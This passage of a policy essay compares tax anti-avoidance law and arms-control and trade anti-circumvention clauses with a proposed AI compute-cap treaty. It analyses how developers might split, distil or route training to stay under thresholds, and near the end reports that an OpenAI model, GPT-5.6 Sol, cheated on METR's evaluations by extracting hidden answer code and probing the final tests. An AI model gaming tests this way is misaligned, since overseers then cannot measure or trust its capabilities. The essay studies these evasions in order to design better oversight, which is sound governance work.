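The appeals court, by two votes to one, disregarded those steps and refused a refund of almost $110 million. Liberty Global had argued that some of the steps, such as choosing how to organize a subsidiary, were basic business decisions outside the doctrine. The court treated the whole series as the transaction because it thought advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by including an ordinary step. It pointed to the four-day timetable and to the company's admission that the first three steps were unlikely to have happened without the sale.

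The case also allows a fair comparison of a general rule with a specific one. The US Treasury had issued a regulation to close this gap, backdated to the start of 2018. A lower court struck the regulation down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation, but the general rule still applied.

Critics object that nobody can tell in advance when the rule applies. Judge Allison Eid, dissenting, thought the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* complains of a lack of meaningful guidance, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* compares the tax agency's approach to "I know it when I see it". In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. Eid's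 new dissent in *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026) noted that the US Tax Court had decided in 2025 that relevance is a separate question from the two statutory tests.

The complaint about guidance is justified, because American judges still disagree about when the doctrine applies, sixteen years after Congress wrote it into statute. The vagueness did not harm Liberty Global, which had admitted that the steps did nothing except save tax, but it is a bigger problem for a company with mixed motives. Section 7701(o) also does not assign the burden of proof, which normally falls on the taxpayer in American tax litigation.

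### The Canadian rule and its revision

Canada adopted its general anti-avoidance rule, section 245 of the Income Tax Act, in 1988. Courts apply it in three steps, set out by the Supreme Court of Canada in *Canada Trustco* (2005). A judge decides whether there was a tax benefit, whether the transaction was an avoidance transaction, and whether the avoidance was abusive because the benefit would be inconsistent with the "object, spirit or purpose" of the provisions used.

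The taxpayer has to disprove that there was a tax benefit and that the purpose was avoidance. The government has to prove abuse, and if abuse is unclear the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt, as Mondaq's *Taxpayers Put Up Your Dukes SCC Speaks on GAAR* explains. This division seems sensible because the taxpayer knows best why it acted, while the government is better placed to explain what its law was meant to achieve. Giving the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt settles unclear cases but does not make the rule any clearer.

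The Supreme Court decided two cases under this test on the same day in 2005 and reached opposite results, as TaxPage (2026) points out. Canada Trustco had bought truck trailers and leased them back to claim depreciation, and the Court let it keep its deductions. The Court denied deductions to the taxpayers in *Mathew*, who had acquired an insolvent lender's losses through a partnership. The results differed because of the purpose of the provisions. Parliament had tied the depreciation deduction to the cost of an asset, which Canada Trustco had paid, but had not meant to let unrelated people trade in losses.

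Losses were also at issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). Section 111(5) of the Act restricts the use of a company's old losses once someone else acquires control of it. Deans Knight arranged for investors to put a new business into a company with old losses without acquiring legal control. Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman’s GAAR crackdown* reports that the company had claimed nearly $65 million in losses and other credits. The Tax Court held that the scheme was not abusive, the Court of Appeal held that it was, and the Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal, seven to one. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) reads the decision as probably covering any result "functionally equivalent" to the one a provision is meant to prevent.

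Section 111(5) was itself a specific anti-avoidance rule, in which Parliament had forbidden one particular form of avoidance. Deans Knight's advisers designed their plan around its wording, and, according to Mondaq, even the tax agency agreed that the company had not broken the text.

Parliament then strengthened section 245 of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) in 2024. The earlier text exempted a transaction undertaken "primarily for bona fide purposes" other than the tax benefit. The current text covers a transaction if the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes". A deal with a strong commercial reason and an almost equally strong tax reason would therefore have passed the old purpose test but would fail the new one. The government must still show abuse, so the object of the provision that the taxpayer relied on now matters more.

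The amendments also make a significant lack of economic substance an important but not conclusive sign of abuse. They add a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit for transactions the taxpayer did not disclose. A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing that it reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an "identical or almost identical" transaction. This exception is a useful protection against vagueness because it lets people safely act on what the authorities have already said.

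### European, treaty and British versions

Article 6 of the European Union's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, adopted in 2016, requires member states to ignore arrangements that are "not genuine" and whose main purposes include a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality. The phrase "to the extent" lets an authority disregard the artificial part of a deal and leave the rest. Article 6 leaves the allocation of the burden of proof to national law.

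The multilateral tax convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) probably contains the harshest version. Under the principal purpose test in Article 7, a government can refuse a treaty benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer keeps the benefit only by establishing that it accords with the object of the treaty. In effect, the taxpayer has to disprove abuse, whereas in Canada the government has to prove it.

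Britain's 2013 rule is the most cautious. It covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. Under this double reasonableness test, the taxpayer wins if a sensible person could consider the arrangement reasonable, even if the judge does not. The tax authority bears the burden of proof and must obtain an opinion from an independent advisory panel before applying the rule. It can proceed even if the opinion is unfavourable, but a court must take the opinion into account.

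| Rule | Purpose | Further condition | Burden of proof | Protection against vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 7701(o) | No substantial purpose apart from tax, or no meaningful economic change | The doctrine is "relevant" | Usually the taxpayer | Earlier case law |
| Canada, section 245 | Tax benefit is one of the main purposes | Misuse or abuse of the provisions | Taxpayer on benefit and purpose, government on abuse | Benefit of the doubt to the taxpayer |
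| EU Article 6 | Tax advantage is one of the main purposes | Not genuine, and defeats the law's object | Left to national law | Exception for valid commercial reasons |
| OECD Article 7 | Treaty benefit is one of the principal purposes | Exception if the benefit fits the treaty's object | Taxpayer on the exception | Examples in the OECD's commentary |
| UK rule | Tax advantage is one of the main purposes | Nobody could reasonably call it reasonable | Tax authority | Panel opinions and approved guidance |

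The British test is attractive for an AI treaty because an inspector could ask whether any competent engineer would have organized the training this way if the threshold had not existed. That question is narrower than whether the training was "abusive", and engineers can answer it from experience.

### Whether such rules deter anyone

Court decisions show that a general rule can defeat a scheme, but they are poor evidence of deterrence, because the schemes and lawful deals that companies drop on their lawyers' advice never reach a court. Liberty Global went ahead with its scheme eight years after Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code with a strict penalty. That is one failure of deterrence, but it doesn't show how many other companies the law discouraged.

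The American record would also be awkward for a before-and-after comparison. Preng and his co-authors report that the tax agency used the 2010 provision sparingly until 2022, then began using it aggressively. If avoidance hardly changed after 2010, the reason might be the wording of the rule or that few inspectors used it.

A simple calculation shows why penalties and detection matter. Suppose that a scheme saves an amount of tax T, and that the authority notices and defeats it with probability p. If the penalty is a fraction f of the tax, the expected gain is

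(1 − p)T − pfT.

If we ignore interest, fees and damage to reputation, the scheme is worth trying whenever p is less than 1/(1 + f). With no penalty, as in Canada before 2024, the scheme pays unless defeat is certain. Canada's 25% penalty lowers the break-even probability to 80%, the American 40% penalty to 71%, and Britain's 60% penalty to 63%. Tax authorities are rarely that likely to defeat a well-hidden scheme, so the penalties probably work best by encouraging disclosure.

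There is some evidence that anti-avoidance rules in tax law cost ordinary businesses money. Preng and colleagues advise companies to document their non-tax reasons even for choices the tax code openly offers, such as whether to finance a subsidiary with debt or shares. They mention a pending case in which the tax agency seeks the 40% penalty from a taxpayer who used a default option in the code. They are lawyers who sell this kind of advice, but honest companies also have to pay for the paperwork they describe.

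### A training project in a hundred parts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with about 10^24 FLOP and avoid the inspections that the MIRI draft requires above 10^22 FLOP. The developer divides the work into 100 runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Every run starts from the saved state of the previous one, so the result is the same as one long run with 99 pauses.

By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of sixteen H100 chips, too small to need declaring, would take about a week for each run and about two years for the whole series. A developer that wanted to finish sooner could use a hundred such clusters to train a hundred variants of a common starting model in parallel, then merge them. Merging takes little compute, but the merged model would probably be weaker than one trained in a single run.

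The elements of a general anti-avoidance rule apply to the sequential project as follows.

**The arrangement.** The developer will describe each run as a separate project. As in *Liberty Global*, the answer is to look at how the runs depend on one another. If each run continues the last, one budget pays for them all, and a single plan divides the training data among them, they form one arrangement, since no one would have paid for run 37 by itself.

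**The benefit** is avoiding the approval and monitoring that a single run of this size would have required. The 100 runs total 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the cap, so the ban would not have applied to a single run, and a developer who asked might have received permission for it.

Scher and colleagues' definitions complicate this because they class any run after a model's pre-training (the first, broad stage of training) as post-training, which has its own cap of 10^23 FLOP. If only the first run is pre-training, the other 99 add up to almost ten times that cap. If all 100 are stages of one pre-training run, the total is legal if approved. A tax court would tax the transaction that the scheme replaced. By the same principle, the series should count as one unapproved pre-training run.

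**Purpose** is harder to show than in Mrs Gregory's case. A company that exists for only a few days is unusual, but pausing a training run is normal, because developers routinely save their work in case a machine fails and can easily restart. The evidence has to come from the developer's plans and from the size of the runs, each of which stops just below 10^22. A university group with sixteen chips might train the same model for one week each month because it shares the machines with other departments. It could eventually reach the same total without thinking about the threshold, and a rule based on purpose would not cover it.

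The developer's conduct clearly conflicts with the object of Article IV, but the developer can argue that each run was below 10^22 FLOP and therefore exempt from oversight under Article IV.3. Liberty Global and Deans Knight relied on literal compliance in much the same way. Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that they chose the threshold partly because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless, and partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Neither reason applies to a hundredth part of a much larger model. But a government could say that it had agreed only to the articles and not to the commentary, so the treaty itself should state the object.

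So a general rule would probably cover the project, but only late and after separate arguments about purpose and object. After two or three runs, the developer could still plausibly claim to be experimenting, and by the time the pattern was obvious, much of the training would be complete.

### Adding related runs together

A specific rule could count all training of the same model as one run. The developer in the example would then need approval before starting the second run, since the two runs together come to almost 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody would have to investigate motives or debate the object of Article IV. The university group would also have to report its second run, which is reasonable because its model is just as capable as one trained in order to evade the treaty.

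The rule needs some care over which computation to add:

- Training that took place before the treaty should not count, or a small adjustment to one of the larger existing models would exceed the cap immediately. Only later training should be added, and for those models the post-training cap of 10^23 should apply to the total.
- If two universities separately adapt the same model, each should count the original training and its own work, but not the other's. Suppose that the original took 8 × 10^21 FLOP under the treaty and each university adds 3 × 10^21. Each version then has a total of 1.1 × 10^22 and needs approval.
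- If somebody merges the two versions, the total is 1.4 × 10^22, with the shared original counted once.

Small developers would have to keep a running total for each model and pass it on with the model. This new burden would be much lighter than having inspectors examine their data or question them about their intentions.

For a project divided into several runs, adding the runs together is better than a general anti-avoidance rule. It gives an earlier and more certain answer, and it also covers developers who accumulate computation without intending to avoid the rules.

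But *Deans Knight* suggests that developers would then look for another way around the rule. A developer who could no longer divide the training of one model might train a hundred separate models, each below the threshold, and then train a final model on their answers. The final model would contain none of their parameters, so a rule that follows parameters from one model to the next would not count the training of the first hundred.

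The drafter could extend the rule to outputs, but it would then cover far too much. Web pages now contain a good deal of text written by AI, so a student who trained a small model on them would have to count the computation of every chatbot that had contributed. A general anti-avoidance rule works better because it would cover the developer, who built the hundred models to avoid the threshold, but not the student, who had no such purpose.

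The same is true of a developer who never merges the hundred models but links them through a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. A specific rule that added together all models used in one product would burden any company that buys a translation model from one supplier and a speech model from another. A general rule could distinguish the two cases by the reason the parts were built separately.

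A general rule can also still be applied when governments cannot agree on an amendment. In the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can block a lasting change to the thresholds. A developer with influence in either government might keep a known gap open for years, much as the Treasury's mistake over consultation left the gap open for Liberty Global.

### Where the comparison with tax fails

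Tax disputes are slow, but the delay is usually tolerable because the government can still recalculate the tax after a ruling. It could do so in each of these cases. The final decision on Gregory's 1928 scheme came in 1935, Deans Knight lost in 2023 over its claims for 2009 to 2012, and the appeals court ruled in 2026 on Liberty Global's 2018 sale. But once a developer has copied a model's trained parameters to other computers, a treaty body cannot recover them by ruling that the training was unlawful.

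An AI clause must therefore work before or during training. Tax law's reward for disclosure may be the most useful feature to borrow. A developer who reveals an unusual arrangement in advance and waits for an answer should be safe from accusations of avoidance. One who says nothing should have to stop training and refrain from copying the model as soon as the technical body opens an inquiry. The Canadian benefit of the doubt could then apply to the finding of a breach but not to the temporary halt, because an unnecessary pause does far less harm than an uncontrolled copy of a dangerous model.

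Tax authorities also have compulsory powers, which courts can enforce. Much of the case against Liberty Global came from its own planning papers, an executive's sworn testimony, and formal admissions during the lawsuit. A treaty body would have no such powers or courts unless the parties created them, and the government that controls the evidence might have sponsored the training.

The most important difference from tax law is that the purpose of a compute cap can be ambiguous. Judges can often work out what a tax provision is for from its history and its place in the code, but a compute cap has at least two possible purposes. If it is meant to limit the scale of training, a developer who finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation has complied with it, just as a driver who buys a more efficient car legitimately pays less fuel duty. If it is meant to prevent dangerous capability,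 the same developer has defeated its purpose.

It's better to state the narrow object and deal with efficient methods elsewhere in the treaty. The broad reading would address better algorithms, which are the most serious gap in the cap, but it would make almost any improvement in efficiency suspect, since the developer would usually know that the improvement kept the work below a threshold. It would also turn the anti-avoidance clause into an equivalent-capability clause without the tests and reference models that such a clause needs.

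A clause on these lines might read:

> (1) All training of an AI system after this Agreement enters into force, together with any such training of other systems whose parameters it incorporates, counts as one training run. (2) If one of the main purposes of an arrangement is to keep training below a threshold in Article IV, and the arrangement defeats the object in paragraph 3, the Parties shall treat it as the training run it replaces. (3) The object of the thresholds is to limit the computation that contributes to any one system, and to let inspectors examine large training runs before they begin. Using a method that needs less computation does not in itself defeat this object. (4) A developer who discloses an arrangement and obtains the Technical Body's approval before proceeding does not breach paragraph 2. (5) While the Technical Body examines an arrangement, no one shall copy, transfer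 or further train the system. (6) A finding under paragraph 2 does not by itself establish an aim of creating artificial superintelligence.

Paragraph 1 is the specific rule and would decide most cases, including the hundred runs. Paragraph 2 covers the hundred teachers with one student, and arrangements nobody has thought of yet. Paragraph 3 uses "contributes to" rather than the narrower "trains" so that computation spent on a teacher can count when the developer separated it from the final model to escape the limit.

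Paragraph 6 is needed because the MIRI draft's presumption of a forbidden aim can lead to military action. Two more runs would bring the developer's total to 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above the cap, and trigger the presumption. A disputed finding about why a developer divided a training run is too weak a basis for military action. An accuser who believes the developer was seeking superintelligence should have to prove it with other evidence.

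## How similar clauses fared in arms control and trade treaties

Governments that sign a treaty lack the powers of a tax authority and mostly have to police one another. Some have still agreed to general clauses against circumvention or forbidden capabilities. Three such clauses come from American-Soviet and American-Russian arms control, where no tribunal had the power to rule on them. A fourth comes from trade law, and judges ruled on it.

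### What treaty law already supplies

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 31 requires anyone interpreting it to give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". Under Article 18, which applies before a treaty is in force, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

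These rules are more useful for interpreting a treaty's words than its numbers. If a treaty limits missile launchers, its purpose can help decide whether a half-built silo counts as one, but it can't lower a limit of 2,400 to 2,300.

Good faith alone does not create obligations that a treaty leaves out. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, it held that good faith obliges parties to apply a treaty reasonably, so that its purpose can be realized. But that treaty already required the two countries to work out joint plans, and the court was telling them how to carry out that duty.

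An express anti-circumvention clause adds an obligation that a government can breach without breaching any other article. It also gives the other parties a specific provision to cite, which matters most if the treaty has a tribunal, because such tribunals can usually decide only disputes about the treaty's own provisions. However, the clause does not settle what counts as circumvention.

### SALT II and transfers to allies

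The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, their second agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. Article XII forbids circumventing the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project).

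This wording hid a disagreement over weapons transfers. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* of November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), had one article on circumvention and another on transfers. The Soviet Union wanted to ban transfers so that the United States could not arm its allies with weapons it had agreed to limit in its own forces. The United States resisted, and only the general clause on circumvention remained.

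America's allies, who wanted cruise missiles or the technology to make them, worried that the general clause would have the same effect. There were at least three readings of it before anyone signed the treaty. In December 1977 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told NATO ministers that his government had made no commitment to withhold such technology, as the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979) recounts. The Soviets reportedly held that transferring cruise missiles or their technology in any form would be circumvention. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who had become a critic of the talks, thought the clause appeared to ban significant transfers of the weapons the treaty limited but was unclear about components and technology.

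The United States told the Soviet Union during the negotiations, and said publicly after signing, that the clause would not alter existing cooperation with its allies or prevent transfers of weapons and technology. In 1980 it agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Trident missiles.

The dispute became public in January 1984, two months after the first American cruise and Pershing II missiles arrived in Western Europe, when the Soviet Union accused the United States of circumventing SALT II through other states. The United States replied by repeating its earlier statement. Senator James McClure, a fierce critic of Soviet conduct, recorded both the charge and the reply in the Congressional Record in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984), and concluded that the United States had preserved its right to deploy the missiles. His conclusion is partly plausible, because Moscow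 knew the American view when it signed. But a government cannot normally settle what a treaty means by announcing its own interpretation, and the Soviet Union had never accepted this one.

Nobody ever decided who was right. Article XVII allowed a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to "consider" compliance questions and ambiguous situations, but it could settle them only if both governments agreed. A British minister told Parliament in February 1984 that the two sides regularly discussed compliance there and that nobody had reported the alleged breaches to the United Nations (Hansard, 1984).

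The clause also had a weak legal basis, because the United States never ratified SALT II. Until 1981, when Washington made clear that it would not ratify, both sides were bound only by the Article 18 duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. After that, they observed the treaty only as a political commitment. President Reagan's 1984 report to Congress applied the Article 18 duty to the suspected Soviet deployment of the SS-16, a banned missile, and found a "probable violation" on evidence it called somewhat ambiguous.

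SALT II also contained a small equivalent-capability clause. Article II defined heavy bombers as four existing types plus any future type that could carry out the same mission in a "similar or superior" manner. The hard case was the Backfire, a bomber already in service that the Soviet Union regarded as medium-range. The negotiators left it off the list instead of applying the capability test, and the Soviet Union gave separate assurances that it would not give the aircraft intercontinental range or build more than about 30 a year. John Lehman, an American critic, objected that nobody can verify a limit on intent. By 1984 McClure was alleging that the Soviet Union was building 32 to 36 a year, a claim that better intelligence could at least confirm or refute.

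Exact limits also led to disputes. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile and counted a missile as new if measurements such as its length or weight differed by more than 5% from those of an existing type. The two governments still disagreed about whether the Soviet SS-25 was new. In his report, Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although he acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous, and the Soviet Union made the same accusation against the United States. They did not agree on rules for measuring large explosions at each other's test sites until 1990. A numerical limit settles how much is allowed, but the parties also need to agree on how to measure compliance.

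The United States openly exceeded SALT II's limits in November 1986, when it deployed its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with cruise missiles, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts*. The breach was evident without Article XII. New START (2010) addressed the old dispute more exactly. Its Article XIII forbids the transfer of the weapons it limits to third parties, as the Soviets had demanded, but exempts existing patterns of cooperation, the exception the Americans had wanted.

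### The ABM Treaty and forbidden capability

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted US and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Its drafters knew that both countries had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles, and that either might upgrade them to shoot down nuclear warheads. Article VI(a), as summarized by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore forbade giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode".

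The ban on capability applied regardless of the owner's intent, but outsiders could not easily judge what an air-defence missile could do. The ban on testing was narrower and easier to monitor because satellites and radars can observe flight tests.

According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints in the ABM Treaty's first fifteen years fell into grey areas, and the two sides dealt with them through agreed statements. In the mid-1970s, the United States objected that the Soviet Union was operating an air-defence radar during missile-defence tests. The activity stopped, and in 1978 the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission adopted a statement with a section on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant (published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Standing Consultative Commission*). An official American account of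 this period, reproduced by the Danish peace archive Fredsakademiet, claims that in every case the United States raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information removed the concern.

The dispute between Washington and Moscow over radar tests is the best evidence that a capability clause can work without a judge. The clause gave Washington grounds to object to conduct that no numerical limit covered, and private talks produced a result. The talks worked partly because Moscow could give up the tests without abandoning any important programme.

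The clearest breach of the treaty concerned a different kind of rule. Early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but radars for tracking objects in space could be anywhere. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking space objects. Reagan reported in 1984 that, judging by its location, direction and capability, the radar was almost certainly illegal. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and his government dismantled it. Satellites could detect the breach because the rule concerned location, but the Soviet Union was able to dispute it for six years because the treaty made an exception for space-tracking radars.

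The ABM Treaty's drafters also expected new inventions. The treaty defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Article V banned the development and testing of space-based systems. Under Agreed Statement D, the parties would discuss specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

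In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop missile defences in space, announced a new reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's definition of an ABM system covered only the three technologies of 1972 (interceptor missiles, launchers and radars). Article V would then allow the United States to develop and test lasers in space, and it would have to discuss limits only before deploying them. He reasoned that Agreed Statement D, which dealt with systems based on newer technologies, would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered them.

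Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the negotiating record. "Currently" could just mean that the three technologies were the examples available at the time. On this view, Agreed Statement D still had a function, because it prevented the parties from deploying lasers at fixed sites on land, where the treaty allowed development and testing.

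Smith and Nunn had the better argument. Their reading gave every provision an effect, and it suited a treaty of unlimited duration, which would have lost much of its value if each new technology were exempt. But Sofaer could also appeal to the ordinary meaning of the text, so Article 31 did not settle the dispute. It was resolved in American politics, where the administration said it would follow the old reading in practice, Congress refused to fund tests that broke it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

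**Speed limits.** By then both countries were building defences against shorter-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. A good defence against those missiles might also stop some strategic ones, so the parties tried to define the forbidden capability in numbers. Talks began in 1993 and ended in September 1997 with two agreed statements.

Under the first, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1997), a system complies with Article VI(a) if its tests stay within these limits:

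- the interceptor never exceeds 3 km per second;
- the target missile never exceeds 5 km per second;
- the target's range is no more than 3,500 km.

The two limits on targets are consistent with each other. On the most efficient path, a missile needs a speed of about 5 km per second to fly 3,500 km and a little over 7 km per second to fly 10,000 km, so permitted test targets would be much slower than most intercontinental missiles. But the limits apply only to testing, and an interceptor tested only against slow targets may still be able to hit a faster one.

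The second statement, also in the Federation of American Scientists' 1997 collection, covered interceptors faster than 3 km per second. It kept the limits on targets and banned space-based interceptors, but did not establish when a faster interceptor was legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that each country still had to determine that for itself. Both sides declared only that they had no plans for land-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The numerical limits therefore settled the legality of the slower systems, which worried Russia least, while the old general wording still governed the faster ones.

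The numerical limits agreed in 1997, 25 years after the ABM Treaty was signed, defined part of its capability clause but never took effect. In 2000 the Russian parliament made the entry into force of START II, another arms treaty, depend on American ratification of the 1997 agreements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The United States did not ratify them and left the ABM Treaty in 2002, ending it.

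### New START and the right to raise a question

New START, which replaced an earlier US-Russian treaty in 2011, had a much weaker catch-all clause. Under Article V, a party that believes "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" may raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The clause does not forbid the weapon, delay it or require the other party to agree that it is new.

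The clause gave only a right to start a discussion, but the two governments still could not agree on what it covered. The United States was considering long-range weapons with conventional warheads, and the US Senate attached an understanding to its approval of the treaty that such weapons would not be new kinds of strategic arms unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. Russia had not accepted that position.

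The more important test came in 2018, when Russia announced several new nuclear weapons. The treaty's existing definitions covered Avangard, a gliding warhead carried by an intercontinental missile, and Russia accepted this and showed the weapon to American inspectors in 2019. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, fitted none of the treaty's categories and were the kind of weapon Article V was meant to address. Russia held that the treaty did not apply to them, and the parties never agreed on limits for either.

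The New START commission last met in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the encyclopedia article *New START* gives 5 February 2026 as the expiry date. A consultation clause is easy to sign because it commits the parties to little. It works only while they are willing to meet, and even then a government can listen to a complaint and continue the disputed activity.

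### Farm subsidies before the World Trade Organization

The Agreement on Agriculture, which came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, limits what governments may spend to make their farm exports cheaper. Article 9.1 lists six kinds of export subsidy, and each country's schedule limits them by product. A government could have invented a seventh kind, so Article 10.1 forbids applying any unlisted export subsidy in a manner which "results in, or which threatens to lead to, circumvention" of those commitments.

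The European Communities used the clause in *US–FSC*, a case about American tax relief for "foreign sales corporations". An American exporter could route its sales through a foreign subsidiary and pay no tax on part of the income. The first panel treated the relief as help with marketing costs, which put it on the Article 9.1 list. In 2000 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because income tax is not a cost of marketing, but it found a breach of Article 10.1 instead. The statute gave exporters a legal right to unlimited relief, so the United States could use up its permitted subsidies and then keep subsidizing exports through the tax system. The Appellate Body did not require proof that circumvention had already happened or that Congress had intended it.

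Congress replaced the law later that year with a similar tax break, and the Appellate Body ruled against that too in 2002. Arbitrators then allowed the Europeans to impose about $4 billion a year in retaliatory tariffs. Congress repealed the replacement in 2004 and removed the last exemptions in 2006. Article 10.1 played only a small part in this outcome, because most of the dispute concerned industrial goods under a separate agreement on subsidies.

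In *US–Upland Cotton*, Brazil challenged American guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of farm goods. The US government repaid the bank if a buyer defaulted, but it charged fees too low to cover the programme's long-term costs. Such guarantees were not on the Article 9.1 list. The United States also pointed to Article 10.2, in which governments promised to negotiate rules on export credits later, and argued that the guarantees could not break rules that did not yet exist.

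The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2005 by two votes to one. The majority thought governments that wanted to leave such a large gap in their commitments would have said so, and that a promise of further rules did not suspend the ones already in force. The dissenting judge thought Article 10.2 showed that negotiators had deliberately postponed the subject. The majority found actual circumvention for cotton and other products on which the United States had promised to give no export subsidies, and for rice, where it had exceeded its limit.

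The judges read "threatens" to mean that circumvention must be likely, so a complaining country has to show more than that a programme could permit it. They thought the lower panel had set too strict a test by requiring an unconditional legal right to the subsidy, but they also rejected Brazil's argument that governments must take precautions against circumvention.

Article 10.3, a neighbouring provision, makes proof easier. A country that exports more of a product than its commitment allows must prove that the excess was not subsidized. Canada failed to prove this for its excess cheese exports in a case decided in 2002. Customs records show how much a country exported, so the burden of proof can shift without anyone having to uncover a hidden subsidy.

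More exact rules eventually followed. Brazil and the United States settled the cotton dispute in 2014, with a payment of $300 million and tighter terms for the guarantees. In December 2015, WTO members agreed in Nairobi to abolish most of the listed export subsidies, limit repayment periods for export credits to 18 months, and require credit programmes to cover their own costs. Article 10.1 had dealt with the guarantees for the ten years before that.

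### What changed when a tribunal could rule

Agreed Statement D and Article 10.2 raised nearly the same legal question. Each provided for future talks about a category the drafters had not fully regulated, and a government later argued that the existing ban did not apply to that category in the meantime. Brazil got a binding ruling about two and a half years after it filed its complaint, while the argument over the ABM Treaty lasted eight years and ended with a change of government in Washington. If the election had gone the other way, the broad reading might have survived regardless of its legal merits.

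A tribunal's decision also helps clarify a clause for governments outside the case. After *US–FSC*, every WTO member knew that a subsidy without an upper limit could breach Article 10.1 before it had pushed exports over any commitment. The arms control commissions could clarify a clause only when all the governments agreed to. They did so for radar tests and slow interceptors, but failed to for the systems that one side valued highly.

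But the comparison makes the tribunal look better than it should. The American tax break was in a published statute and the losses on the guarantees were in government accounts, whereas judges in an ABM case would have needed secret data on missiles. The winners in trade cases could retaliate with tariffs, and the losing side could recover from the damage. Even so, the final repeal of the tax exemptions came nine years after the European complaint. A country can also disable a tribunal it dislikes. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal.

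A clause on AI training would probably face the same evidence problem as arms control, since the most worrying projects would be secret. Its drafter could still borrow the wording of Article 10.1, which applies to a measure's effects and so avoids the inquiry into motive that a tax-style clause requires. Either version would need the same exception for more efficient training methods.

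## Proving a breach when compute is not the test

When a clause does not depend on compute, proving a breach involves two separate tasks. Inspectors must measure what an AI system can do, and if nobody has told them about the system, they must first find it. A better capability test won't help them find a hidden laboratory, and if they do get inside one, they may still be unable to show that its system is illegal.

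### Measuring a system that inspectors have

A drafter who wanted to put a number on general ability might well choose the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of computing tasks and then gives the tasks to a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that one recent model faced more than 100 of them, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

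p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

How strict a limit is depends heavily on the success rate it uses. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of 10 hours or less. A ban on systems that can "do 40 hours of work" would therefore be four times stricter at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

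In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and it also hid code in trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column applies an imagined treaty that bans any system with a horizon above 40 hours.

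| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour ban |
|---|---|---|---|
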